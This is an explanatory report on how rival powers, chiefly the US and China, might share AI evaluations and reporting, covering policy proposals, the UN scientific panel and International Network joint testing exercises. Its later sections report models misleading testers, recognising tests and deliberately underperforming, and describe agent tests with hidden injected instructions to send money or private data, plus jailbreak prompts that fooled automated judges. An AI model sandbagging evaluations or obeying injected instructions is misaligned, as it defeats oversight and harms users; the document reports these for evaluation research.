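# Shared AI evaluation and reporting among rival powers

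## What would rival powers share, and what would they go on contesting?

Shared AI evaluation and reporting is the branch of international AI governance in which governments try to agree on how to test advanced AI models and what to tell one another about them. The two governments that matter most to it, the United States and China, are also rivals in building the technology. They compete over computer chips, data and standards, the written specifications that products must meet. In a hybrid arrangement, rival states share some evaluation methods and some reporting while they continue to compete in these areas. No single agreement creates such an arrangement today, but separate pieces exist: scientific panels, joint tests by the government institutes of the International Network, several reporting schemes and a young US–China dialogue on AI.

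### The terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. It is similar to a crash test, in which engineers run every car into the same barrier at the same speed so that buyers can compare the results. An AI tester might ask a model for help with a cyberattack in hundreds of wordings and count how often it complies. Governments care most about testing frontier models, which are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time.

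A reporting norm is a shared expectation, binding or voluntary, about what developers or states disclose, to whom and when. Drug companies have to tell regulators about serious side effects, and an AI developer might similarly have to tell its government about a planned training run or a dangerous failure. An incident channel is a standing line that one government uses to warn another of a serious AI event.

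Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Training a frontier model takes thousands of powerful chips working together for months. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-2. Because a few firms make the chips, governments can restrict access to them through export controls, which limit the sale or remote use of a technology abroad.

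A model learns from data, which may include another model's answers or a family's holiday pictures on a public website. Training a model on another model's outputs is called distillation, and it can pass on some of the other model's abilities.

Finally, a technical standard is a written specification agreed in a standards body. Laws and contracts may then require people to follow it. Any toaster sold in France fits any French socket because manufacturers follow a standard for plugs. States fight over standards because a firm that already makes the chosen design has a head start over competitors that must retool their factories.

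### Two layers and a blurred boundary

In a hybrid arrangement, rival powers would share test methods, scientific assessments of risk and warnings about incidents, but go on contesting chips, data and technical standards. If Chinese engineers get better at spotting a model that deceives its testers, Americans lose little and may avoid an accident that would have reached them too, whereas a chip in a Chinese data centre is one that no American firm can use.

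In practice the layers overlap. Belfield describes a case in which several governments' AI safety institutes (the public bodies that test advanced models) agree on the best steps for evaluating some danger, and each government then writes those steps into its own rules. He observes that this "would be a standard". A method that began as shared science would then determine which products may enter a market, and would give the country that designed it a commercial advantage.

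Sharing test results also carries risks. A score on a hard test shows what a model can do, and so how far ahead its makers are, while a list of failed safeguards shows attackers where the model is vulnerable. Information that would prove compliance to a rival may also reveal secrets the rival can use, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. Belfield suggests that a state could reassure an adversary by sharing redacted results "without conceding any advantage", but he does not show how.

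Safety reporting also overlaps with the contest over chips. Regulators would like to select models for scrutiny by how dangerous they are, but often learn this only after training, so they have used compute as a stand-in. In 2024 several governments had thresholds of around 10^26 FLOP for extra scrutiny. A developer that reports crossing a threshold also reveals something about the size of its data centres, which rivals competing over chips want to know.

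### The main actors

The figures here come from *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the mid-2026 summits written for a dialogue among AI policy specialists.

- The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examines models under voluntary agreements with five developers.
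- China has about 15 per cent, and is building an institution of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries have signed.
- The European Union has a binding AI Act, though it has put off the duties on high-risk systems by 16 months.
- The middle powers, among them Canada and the United Kingdom, lack the two leaders' scale and increasingly make pacts with one another.
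- The United Nations runs a scientific panel of 40 members and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought all 193 member states to Geneva in July 2026.
- The leading developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and Alibaba in China, build the models and therefore hold most of the information that anyone would share.

### Five positions

People who have thought about this disagree over how much belongs in the shared layer, and over who should run it.

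The widest proposal, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), puts the UN at the centre. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote it for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. Ó hÉigeartaigh works at Cambridge, but the writing group came from Chinese institutions. They favour the UN for its legitimacy, arguing that AI risks cross borders, that no state can contain them alone, and that only the UN seats nearly every government. When "small cliques" write the rules, they argue, the rules cover few countries and other countries lose trust.

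Zeng and colleagues want common testing platforms and benchmark datasets, and mutual recognition of standards, so that countries can accept one another's rules without starting afresh. Companies and research institutes would have to run standardised risk assessments and share the results. Technical experts would handle routine risks, and national leaders would handle the most serious ones. Much of the design comes from nuclear safety, where states already review each other's plants and must notify neighbours of an accident. China appears open to the general idea. The Irish Times, in *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), described it as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

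However, the plan covers much of what the powers contest. The duty to share information would extend to the allocation of compute and the use of data, and the same authors count export controls among the forces that damage cooperation. Washington would give up part of its advantage by joining. It is also unclear whether the plan offers what UN members most want. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before Geneva, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Participants in the policy dialogue also pointed out that China's new organisation had attracted no Western members and few African ones, which is hard to reconcile with a complaint about cliques.

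Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that testing is not enough. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is concerned with AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They say that nobody knows how to make such a system share human values, including any regulator or standards body that might be asked to certify one. They therefore propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that stops development until someone knows how.

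The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. To make cheating hard, the parties would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites. The ceiling is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the permitted compute, by the proposal's own estimate.

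Scher and colleagues justify going this far by arguing that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is far beyond the risk societies accept from nuclear plants, and that nobody can stop alone. They estimated in late 2025 that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months, and that a US–China pause without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years. They acknowledge the drawbacks, including lost benefits, the end of the American lead and possible leaks through inspection, and concede that the political will does not exist. Their proposal would take chips out of the contest and make them the main object of joint control, so little of the two-layer hybrid would remain.

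Belfield's proposal keeps the rivalry and tries to make use of it. He describes four institutions that could develop in sequence. First, each country would regulate large training runs at home. Second, an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set common safeguards and check that states follow them. Third, a chip agreement would pressure states to comply, because a country without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. Fourth, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a joint project.

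He expects this to work because the supply chain is narrow. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each controlled good in the nuclear trade has six to 59 manufacturers. He rules out a joint project with China as "neither feasible nor desirable", given the technology's military value and the danger of theft. But he thinks an allied project would frighten Beijing less than a purely American one, because allies would find it hard to plan a surprise attack together. He also thinks the project's internal risk assessments could later serve as evidence for adversaries. He scores the allied project against a private and a national one on seven criteria, and it comes first on five and last on feasibility.

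Two of his premises have not held up equally well. He assumes that compute will keep driving progress, and says the scheme would be much less compelling if it did not. When he wrote, a US executive order also required developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump rescinded that order in 2025. Trump's June 2026 order lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and expressly rejects compulsory licensing.

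The American government's position is that there should be no global rules on AI. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that, ahead of the G20's December summit in Miami, Washington would press members not to set up new oversight bodies.

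Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, made the economic argument in a speech covered by IANS in *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He wants governments to treat AI as an opportunity before they treat it as something to restrict, and he measures a country's sovereignty by its ability to contribute to the next breakthrough. He spoke at a meeting of Pax Silica, a US-led group of 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, so his position is tied to an alliance in an area that rival powers would go on contesting. Trump adds that international governance could hold the US back in its race with China. His argument has force if nobody can verify the rules, because they would then restrict only the side that intends to follow them.

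A government that opposes global rules can still share some things. *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that at a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump repeated his objection to "any form of globalist regulation" and in the same remarks said that AI has "some bad elements" which need careful management. His government tests models at home and talks to Beijing, but it refuses to accept an institution with authority over it.

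The last position starts from that refusal. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) calls global coordination "unrealistic" for now, because it would need a common view of the threats, uniform standards and binding enforcement, and rivals have good reason to hide their capabilities and weaknesses. Mengesha recommends starting at several levels at once, such as inside one country, between two friendly governments and within one industry. The procedures need only be compatible, so that these efforts can be connected later if trust grows.

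Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, infrastructure operators and agencies file plans in advance, stating what event would make them act and what they would then do. He draws on climate cooperation experiments in which players stopped contributing to a common defence when they did not know where the threshold for disaster lay, even though they wanted the group to succeed. Sharing plans should ease that problem. However, this is an analogy from small laboratory groups, and Mengesha warns that organisations may file plans they do not intend to carry out.

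Britain and Canada took this partial approach in October 2026, when they agreed to share information on frontier risks and good practice in evaluation (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). A month later Canada signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, alongside other countries and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Britain and Canada are long-standing allies, though, and nobody has yet shown that agreements between allies lead to agreements between rivals. For the harder case of Washington and Beijing, participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarise suggested narrow subjects on which the two might cooperate, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

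### The charge that rivalry leaves only minimum pledges

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, doubts that such cooperation can achieve much while leaders talk of a race. He argues that each power fears a binding limit will hold it back more than its rival, so negotiators reduce ambitious plans to "minimalist pledges" that require no one to give anything up. His examples are the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, whose only firm commitment was to meet again, and the G7's Hiroshima Process, under which developers report on their risk management voluntarily.

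He documents the American side thoroughly, using sources that range from Senate hearings to company submissions. He has less evidence for the Chinese side, as he admits, because outsiders must infer Beijing's motives from speeches and changes in published rules. His account fits a more recent episode, in which officials updated the Hiroshima reporting framework in May 2026 but the G7 leaders' texts in June did not mention it.

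A pledge to meet again can still lead to further agreement. Six months after Bletchley, governments met in Seoul, and ten countries and the EU agreed to form the International Network. But China was not one of them. The minimum grew among allies, so Abiri's criticism still applies between rival powers, where it matters most.

### Four tests

The disagreements above turn on questions of fact, and four of them can serve as tests of any hybrid arrangement.

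The best evidence that governments are sharing is a method, a result or a warning that one sent and another received. Declarations are weak evidence. Britain and Canada, for instance, say they are "exploring" coordinated evaluations, which doesn't show that they have begun any.

An exchange that works in a quiet month may not survive a dispute. The best time to check is just after a new export control or an accusation of theft, when the easiest way to retaliate is to stop answering messages.

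Rival powers may doubt the content of the evaluation reports they share, because a state may want to look weaker or safer than it is. Redaction protects secrets, but it also keeps the recipient from telling a harmless cut from one that hides the main finding.

Whether sharing lowers risk is the hardest of the four questions to answer, because the worst disasters at issue have not occurred. The evidence has to come from formal models, lesser incidents and the history of other technologies. Sharing could be frequent, durable and honest without making anyone safer. Scher and colleagues would expect this, since a test can detect a danger without removing it. Mengesha would accept smaller gains, such as a faster joint response when something goes wrong.

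## Can scientific panels give rivals a common account of AI's risks?

In a scientific assessment, experts review the published research on a subject and report which conclusions it supports, where researchers disagree and what nobody has studied yet. An assessment is probably the easiest thing for rival powers to share, because it draws on public papers and no government has to hand over a model, a test result or a warning.

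Rivals will ignore an assessment they distrust, so it matters who picks the authors, what they may conclude, who reads the draft and whether governments must approve it. The best-known model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes how it works in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while the scientists remain responsible for the evidence. A full cycle takes six or seven years, and approval has become harder as climate science has become more political.

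Getting governments to approve a summary is slow, but a government that has accepted one can't easily claim a year later that the science is unsettled. The two bodies that now assess AI don't ask governments to approve their text, so they have given up this constraint on governments in return for speed and independence.

### The International AI Safety Report

The older of the two grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit, where governments asked for a shared review of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the most cited researchers in the field, has led it from the start. According to the UK government, an interim version preceded the full report, which came out in January 2025, before the AI summit in France. The second full edition appeared in February 2026, shortly before the next summit, in New Delhi.

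Its mandate covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how people might manage them. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition. About 30 governments, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, name people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide the final content. The report does not recommend policies.

China and the United Kingdom were among the governments that backed the 2026 edition. The United States had backed the previous edition but did not back this one. American scientists still contributed, an early sign that researchers can take part without their government's backing.

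### The UN panel and the vote on its members

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) has a wider remit and a firmer legal basis. The UN General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting at which governments discuss the panel's findings.

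Under the resolution, the Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. They serve in a personal capacity and must declare conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they produce one summary of existing research, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they may add shorter briefs. They may not cover military AI. Governments can give the co-chairs their views up to twice a year but cannot vote on the text.

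The resolution does not specify who reviews a draft or how members settle disagreements. Oweke says governments could not agree on detailed rules and accepted a vague text instead. Developing countries wanted a channel for governments to guide the panel, but richer countries firmly refused. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, although four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American ones.

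The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, although the United States could have forced one. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

By February 2026 the American position had hardened. When the Secretary-General's 40 names came before the Assembly, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the names by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, Newsday reported. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Ukrainian delegate explained that the Russian nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a management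 role at a leading state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Britain voted in favour but asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disputes.

The panel therefore includes two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian. The Chinese members are Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Haitao Song, who heads an AI institute in Shanghai.

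### What the panel concluded about testing

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, about four months after its first meeting. The panel concludes that AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure it, and gives six reasons why testing is hard. A comprehensive report is due in 2027.

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else. They design most of the safety tests themselves, and government experts mostly see the data that companies choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors check.

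The tests also have weaknesses. A model may have seen the questions and answers during training, in which case its score is a poor guide to how it would handle new questions. Many tests have become too easy to distinguish between the leading models, which all score close to 100 per cent. Even hard tests don't stay hard for long. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months.

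Some models also mislead their testers, and some can tell that they are being tested. A model that can do both could deliberately fail a test for dangerous abilities, either on its own or because a person instructed it to. Such instructions matter more between rivals, since a government might want its models to look weaker than they are. The last difficulty is testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks using other software. An agent's behavior depends on its tools, its users and the other agents it meets, so the panel wants testers to examine the whole system as people use it.

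It describes some remedies, but each needs scarce money or access. Realistic simulated environments make better tests than quizzes, but they cost more and few organisations have paid for them. Researchers can look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal calculations if the developer gives them access. Monitoring a model after release would also help, but there is no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy, and developers can't see how people use downloaded models.

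The panel is frank about how much it doesn't know. It says governments face an "evidence dilemma" in which they can act before the evidence is good, or wait for it and perhaps be too late. For example, studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make a biological weapon, but the panel says the size of this risk is poorly understood. It also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary company pledges, and found little evidence about how well they work in practice. So it can't yet tell governments whether more testing or reporting would make people safer.

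Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, told reporters at a United Nations briefing that the findings were "the minimum we all agree on". The report's disclaimer is more cautious, describing a broad consensus and adding that no member is expected to endorse every point. The members came through an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates, so all of them already thought a UN assessment worth their time. The ban on military subjects also kept them off the topic on which Americans, Chinese and Russians would have found it hardest to agree.

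The two assessments are also connected, which makes their agreement less persuasive. Bengio leads one body and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the evidence dilemma. Participants in the policy dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought international meetings were converging on a common list of risks, partly because both reports cover job losses, biological threats and cyberattacks. But a government that distrusts the International AI Safety Report has little reason to treat the UN panel's report as independent confirmation.

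### The American objection

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the fullest statement of the American case at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that AI governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He also said that international bodies would bring bureaucracy and central control, and that controls adopted in the name of safety would make the use of AI for tyranny more likely.

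He also argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established firms from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He cited nuclear power as a warning, saying it could have brought abundance if countries had not abandoned it for decades. He singled out the UN's Global Dialogue, then five months away, for "a general atmosphere of fear".

Kratsios did want some rules from Congress to protect children, workers and intellectual property, partly because Americans won't use a technology they don't trust. He offered other countries American AI systems that they could run on their own soil, with financing from US agencies and technical volunteers from the Peace Corps. His rejection of international authority over AI suited this export programme, since common rules might slow the sales.

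The American delegate at the General Assembly applied the same reasoning to the panel. She called it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

Supporters of the panel replied in different ways. Spain, speaking also for Costa Rica, defended global governance itself, arguing that AI makes countries depend on one another and requires frameworks "that no State can build by itself". Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries and China, wanted those countries to have a fair part in shaping the rules. Bengio offered a narrower defence, telling reporters that the panel makes no recommendations because facts and preferences are different things and mixing them compromises the facts. He cited the political wrangling over IPCC summaries as an example. Ressa said this restraint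 makes the report usable in both Washington and Beijing.

A reporter at the briefing asked whether concentrating on describing the science was also a weakness. She said that the IPCC took the same approach thirty years ago, that it did not work, and that many IPCC experts have since begun telling governments what to do. Bengio answered that the Global Dialogue exists to discuss policy and that scientists remain free to campaign in their own names, as he does.

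The American complaint is weak against the panel itself, because 40 people summarising published research can't regulate anyone, but it is stronger against the process around the panel. The founding resolution requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to seek "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance", which is a step towards what Kratsios rejects. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also drew a policy lesson that the scientists had been careful not to draw. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), when he presented their findings he told governments "Do not wait" and warned that people lose their say as AI advances without shared rules. An official in Washington could reasonably see the science as the first stage of a campaign for regulation.

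Kratsios is less convincing on developing countries. Many of them voted for the panel, which they would be unlikely to do if such bodies shut them out. They may have wanted help building AI more than safety research, but buying American systems would not solve the problem the panel describes, which is that most states depend on AI they cannot inspect or audit.

### The reception in Geneva

Bengio and Ressa presented the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 60 ministers came.

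The United States took part at working level, represented by Katie Strickland, an adviser in Kratsios's office. According to the summary by Tanner and colleagues, she spoke about adoption, economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty. China sent its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, who spoke on "Bridging AI Divides" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). In February, China had likewise asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The European Union was closer to the panel's own concerns. It wanted a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

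Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to implementation. CADE identified AI divides, capacity, human rights, children and international cooperation as the recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary. That list omits better testing, the first subject in the panel's findings. Some participants in the later policy dialogue were still encouraged, because the panel had widened the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the talk in Geneva too abstract to lead to anything specific.

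In Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), Chinese academics in Shanghai praised the report for replacing a contest of opinions with common evidence. They called for independent assessment of models and a unified channel for reporting incidents. When Bengio briefed a Security Council meeting on AI in September, he similarly asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

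### What would count as influence

Experts from rival states can evidently describe AI's risks in the same words. Ressa said that national differences were not the hardest part of the work, and the match between Fudan's proposals and Bengio's suggests that experts beyond the 40 members also use this vocabulary.

Scientists' participation in the panel tells us little about their governments. Two Americans helped write its report even though their government had opposed the panel's appointment. China supported the panel, but this required little of Beijing, because a vote for the panel doesn't commit anyone to test a model or disclose a result. Neither power seems to be paying for the work. The donors that Fudan names are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, an American foundation.

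Better evidence would be a government doing something difficult or inconvenient and citing the panel's findings as its reason. Washington or Beijing might give outside evaluators deeper access to its companies' models, or replace developers' self-set thresholds with ones that others can check. The two governments might also adopt the same definition of an incident, so that a warning from one would mean the same thing to the other. President Trump's order on early government access to frontier models isn't evidence of the panel's influence, because it dates from 2 June 2026, a month before the report.

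The UN process faces two nearer tests. The second Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, and the common understandings governments reach there may or may not include evaluation. In the session that opens in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

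## What have governments learned from testing models together?

Joint testing demands more of governments than the UN panel does, since the panel's members can do their work by reading. In joint testing, several institutes have to run the same test on the same model and then show one another how they got their scores when the scores disagree. The International Network has published three such exercises, which show in detail what sharing evaluation involves.

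### Ten members and a new name

The Network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China has not joined.

In December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from its name, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator.

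The change can look like a retreat from safety. Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025 (UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements*), and the American institute had become CAISI, whose full name contains neither "safety" nor "security". The American account of the Network's purpose also has little to do with preventing accidents. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" (NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026).

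Alternatively, the members may have settled on a narrower aim they could all support. Governments that disagree about the risk of an AI catastrophe can still agree on how to measure what a model does. The British announcement, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* described a move towards rigorous, comparable measurement and away from institutional safety frameworks.

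The narrower-aim reading fits the Network's work better. Its members were already concentrating on method in 2024, when they still called themselves safety institutes, and their pilot exercise tested models on school mathematics. American participation also fits this reading. The United States helped lead the pilot and later hosted the San Diego meeting on measurement, but it is not listed as a participant in either of the 2025 exercises, which tested safeguards and the behaviour of agents. However, the guidance the Network published in 2026 gives some support to the retreat reading, because it leaves out tests of safeguards.

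### The pilot: three institutes, one model, different scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K consists of math word problems for schoolchildren. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to catch models that make something up. MMMLU covers fourteen languages, and only the American institute ran it. The institutes reported the results in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

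The institutes used GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 to learn how to run a test together, although they knew these benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart. The scores, in per cent, were as follows.

| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after joint debugging | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

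The GSM8K gap was puzzling because all three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step before answering. Singapore and the United States had even used the same eight examples, yet their scores were 6.5 points apart. So the teams exchanged their code and output logs and read the model's answers together.

They found two causes. The institutes had set different limits on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model could write, and their software picked the final answer out of the model's text differently. If a limit cuts the model off mid-calculation, or the software misses an answer because of how the model wrote it, a correct solution scores nothing. After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

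Singapore's first result implied that the model got about one problem in ten wrong. The corrected result implied about one in 26, so more than three-fifths of the apparent mistakes came from faults in the test. Even after the debugging, a regulator with a pass mark of 95% would have failed the model on the British result and passed it on the American one.

On SQuAD2.0 nobody had made a mistake. The score there is called F1, and it combines precision (how much of the model's answer belongs in the correct one) with recall (how much of the correct answer the model gave):

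F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Britain gave the model basic instructions with no examples, and Singapore gave it basic instructions with four. The Americans asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and their score was more than nine points above Britain's. The American score is a better guide to what the model can do with expert help, while the British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get. The institutes recommended reporting the spread of scores across different set-ups.

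Among allies this is a technical matter, but a rival could exploit it. A government that wanted its model to look weak could test it with basic instructions and truthfully report the low score.

On MMMLU, the model did best in English and much worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the Americans had written all the worked examples in English, and the members thought examples in each language might help the model reason more consistently.

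### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

The next exercise addressed the language problem. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The members presented it at the Paris summit in February 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

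The institutes tested two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 and Mistral Large, which is made by a French company. They translated about 700 English prompts into as many as nine other languages, including French, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, which produced more than 6,000 new prompts. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

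Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A separate AI model marked each response as acceptable or unacceptable. People at the institutes who knew the language then marked the same responses, and their verdict counted when the two disagreed.

On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Both models were usually a little safer in English, though results in the other languages stayed within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. On privacy, English results were worse than those in other languages. Jailbreaks were the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model responded acceptably only about half the time.

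The institutes anonymised the results, so readers can't tell whether Mistral's or Google's model was safer. That was reasonable for an exercise about method, but it means nine friendly governments tested two public models without publishing anything a buyer or regulator could use as evidence against either company.

The automated judge was much less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with the human markers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese responses, 15 per cent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin ones. It often failed to flag responses that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt was a question about whether a lock of a named man's hair would work for a DNA test. The model's response described the condition the hair needed to be in and recommended consulting a lawyer. The automated judge accepted the response because it was factual and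 included a warning, but the human marker rejected it because so much detail amounted to encouragement.

Some problems with translated prompts came from differences between countries' laws, which better translation wouldn't fix. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, judged the responses by Canadian law. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so helping was legal there. Chinese and American testers would probably face many more cases like this, because their countries' laws on speech, privacy and state secrets differ much more than copyright terms do.

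Vij and colleagues treat their numbers as indicative because they come from a single run in each language, and most languages had only a few markers. But they found that over 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages came from differences in what the models wrote, not from differences of opinion among the markers.

### Agents, and what a failure means

The third exercise, dated 17 July 2025, tested AI agents. The same nine governments took part, again without the United States. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls it the largest that members have run.

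Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two models acted as agents, using simulated tools so they could not cause real harm. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to open contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. A few were vague, such as a request to send information to someone who shares a name with another contact. Two more models judged the agents' work, and human markers made the final decisions.

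One agent passed 46 per cent of its tasks on average and the other 23 per cent. Both scores were far below those in the earlier exercise on conversations, which Seah and colleagues take as a sign that agents may be harder to keep safe. The comparison is loose, though, because the models and tasks differed and a "fail" did not always mean that an agent had done something dangerous. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't use its tools, and in English, agents failed about 30 per cent of harmless tasks for technical reasons. The French team concluded that a single overall pass rate is extremely difficult to interpret.

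The Canadian team's work on Farsi shows how a model can appear safe because it is incompetent. On tasks involving sensitive information, the weaker agent's safety score was eight points higher in Farsi than in English. The team thought this was because the agent was too poor at following Farsi instructions to carry out malicious ones, rather than because it was more careful. They expect such models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves, so a good safety score may not hold for a model's next version.

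Automated judges did worse at marking agents than conversations. The two judges disagreed with the human markers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases. In one task, an agent was asked to transfer money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. The judges were more lenient than the human markers in most languages but stricter in Mandarin. If governments relied on these judges to compare models across languages, some of the differences they found would come from the judges rather than the models.

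Some agents also produced text showing that they recognised the simulation. In English, this happened at least twice with one agent and five times with the other. One of them generated a false identity for a social security application and added that such "simulations" should be used responsibly. Unrealistic tools were part of the cause, and Seah and colleagues recommend making them more like real software.

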